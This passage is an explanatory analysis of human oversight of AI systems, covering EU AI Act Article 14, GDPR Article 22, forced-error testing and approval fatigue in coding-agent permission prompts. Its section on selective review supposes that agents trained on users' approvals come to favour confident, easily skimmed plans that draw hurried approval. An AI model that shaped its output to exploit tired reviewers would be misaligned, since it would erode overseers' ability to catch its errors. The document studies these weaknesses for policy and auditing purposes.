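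Meeting legal and philosophical standards of oversight also depends on whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. A controller can usually do this with a radar display, but a user reading a permission prompt often cannot.

### How the verdicts differ

Suppose that the controller had been watching both aircraft before the advice appeared, and that the programmer glanced at the command without finding out which branches it would delete. The standards then give these results:

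| Standard | Controller, after five seconds | Programmer, at the fiftieth prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse, and responsibility | Met | Met |
| Stops many more bad plans than no review would | Likely for obvious errors, unknown for subtle ones | Probably not met |
| Sterz and colleagues' four conditions | Probably met | Power to refuse is met, knowledge and attention are doubtful |
| Tracking and tracing | Probably met | Tracking fails for this command |
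| Baum and Laux's prepared overseer | Probably met, though the controller is also a gate | Not met |

Different facts would reverse most of these verdicts. A controller who learns of the conflict from the beep and accepts the turn because they believe the software is always right, as some of the Swedish participants seem to have done, would meet only the standard in the top row. A programmer who created the branches and spends five seconds reading the command might meet all of the standards.

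The answer is the same for all four people under the authority standard. The standard can help decide who has to explain an accident, but it is a poor guide to whether the review would have prevented one.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, says that the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

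- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

These are abilities, and Article 14 doesn't say how often people must use them successfully. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets it as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. The paper also cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament ruptures. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure doesn't measure how often they caught the AI's mistakes, but it suggests that people who can disagree may not do so.

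Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in a public place. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But the second person may add very little if both trust the software for the same reasons.

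None of these duties applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them with effect from 27 July 2026. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

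An ordinary coding agent is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems, so Article 14 usually won't apply to the programmer's approval prompt. A company whose system is on the list can't avoid Article 14 by adding a human approver, because human involvement doesn't change the classification, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains.

### Turning the requirement into a test

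Companies still lack detailed official advice on meeting these requirements. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission promises separate guidelines on compliance.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two ways auditors might check compliance. Auditors could use a checklist to confirm that someone has warned the overseer about automation bias and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an overseer could pass without ever catching an error. Auditors could instead run an experiment to measure whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them. This would be better evidence, but it takes expertise and money, its results may not apply to other workplaces, and it may need repeating when the software or the staff change.

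*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for employers, such as whether the interface is designed to reduce automation bias and whether more than one person oversees each case. An employer could answer yes to both without knowing how many unfair rejections its reviewers approved.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, comes closer to measuring a catch rate. Its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs. In one example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice and correct it. The guideline sets no pass mark. It confines the tests to training and test environments, because a wrong output in real use could cause a real mistake. That precaution is sensible for insulin, but people may be more alert during a test than at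 the end of an ordinary shift.

### Data protection and aviation rules

Separately, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people when they are "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux argue that, by its wording alone, a perfunctory sign-off could satisfy the article.

Regulators have interpreted it more strictly. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement must be meaningful, not just a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's regulator has warned that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A 97% approval rate could therefore raise suspicion, although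 a careful reviewer with good records could show that the assessments were genuine.

In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even when the lender's employee formally makes the final decision.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI into three levels according to how people and machines share the work. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works with a person as a team, and Level 3 covers advanced automation. A system whose advisories a controller is free to accept or reject would normally belong in Level 1. The levels describe who has authority, so a system's level could be the same whether the controller checks every advisory or none.

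Article 14, the Spanish guide and the definitions of the aviation levels set no minimum catch rate or minimum time per decision. A minimum time would be a bad rule, since a reviewer can wait thirty seconds without reading. A minimum catch rate would be more useful, but a regulator would also have to specify how difficult the seeded errors must be and limit false rejections.

### Approving everything or reviewing selectively

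The Spanish guide recommends that, in high-risk uses, a person usually validate each action, even when there are many. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this can work. Agents produce actions and explanations faster than people can review them, and users have to supervise while trying to get something done. Repeated approvals make users less attentive, and leaving the work to an agent may gradually erode the skills needed to judge it.

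They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, hurried approvals will reward plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, and those plans will encourage more hurried approvals.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, told a US government consultation that approval fatigue, in which users stop scrutinising what they approve, is a core vulnerability. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Some of it comes from users' own reports, and some from other tasks, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Nobody has shown that programmers catch fewer bad commands after a year of using agents. The feedback loop is a reasonable worry, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test it.

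One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That explains why overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

Their remedies include planting errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They would leave checks that need no judgement to software and save people's attention for decisions that need it. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing any better. Microsoft has likewise proposed sending only uncertain or higher-impact actions to a person.

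Having a person review only the commands a classifier blocks could protect people better than requiring approval for every command, based on Anthropic's figures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed commands are dangerous. Reviewers who performed like the testers would stop about 3 of them. A classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of harmless ones would stop about 18 dangerous commands and 4 harmless ones. A person would then review about 22 blocked commands instead of 1,000 prompts.

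Much depends on what that person may do with the 22. Anthropic's testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If their approvals had overruled the classifier, only 137 commands would have stayed blocked, and almost all of its benefit would have disappeared. People would probably take more care after seeing a warning, but the result is still a reason to make overruling a block harder than approving an ordinary prompt. Yan's participants did no better with fewer prompts, so the extra protection may come mostly from the software's blocks rather than from fresher reviewers.

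Article 14 seems to allow selective review, because it requires that people be able to intervene and that oversight measures be proportionate to the risk, but not that someone approve every action. The Spanish guide cautions against letting a system act before review because some harm is hard to reverse. That is a good reason to always require approval for irreversible actions, but a weaker reason to require it for every test run.

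Having people approve every plan becomes even less practical when agents deal mainly with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists among the dangers that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene. An organisation can still limit what its agents may agree to and audit a sample of their exchanges, but it may have no control over the other side's agents.
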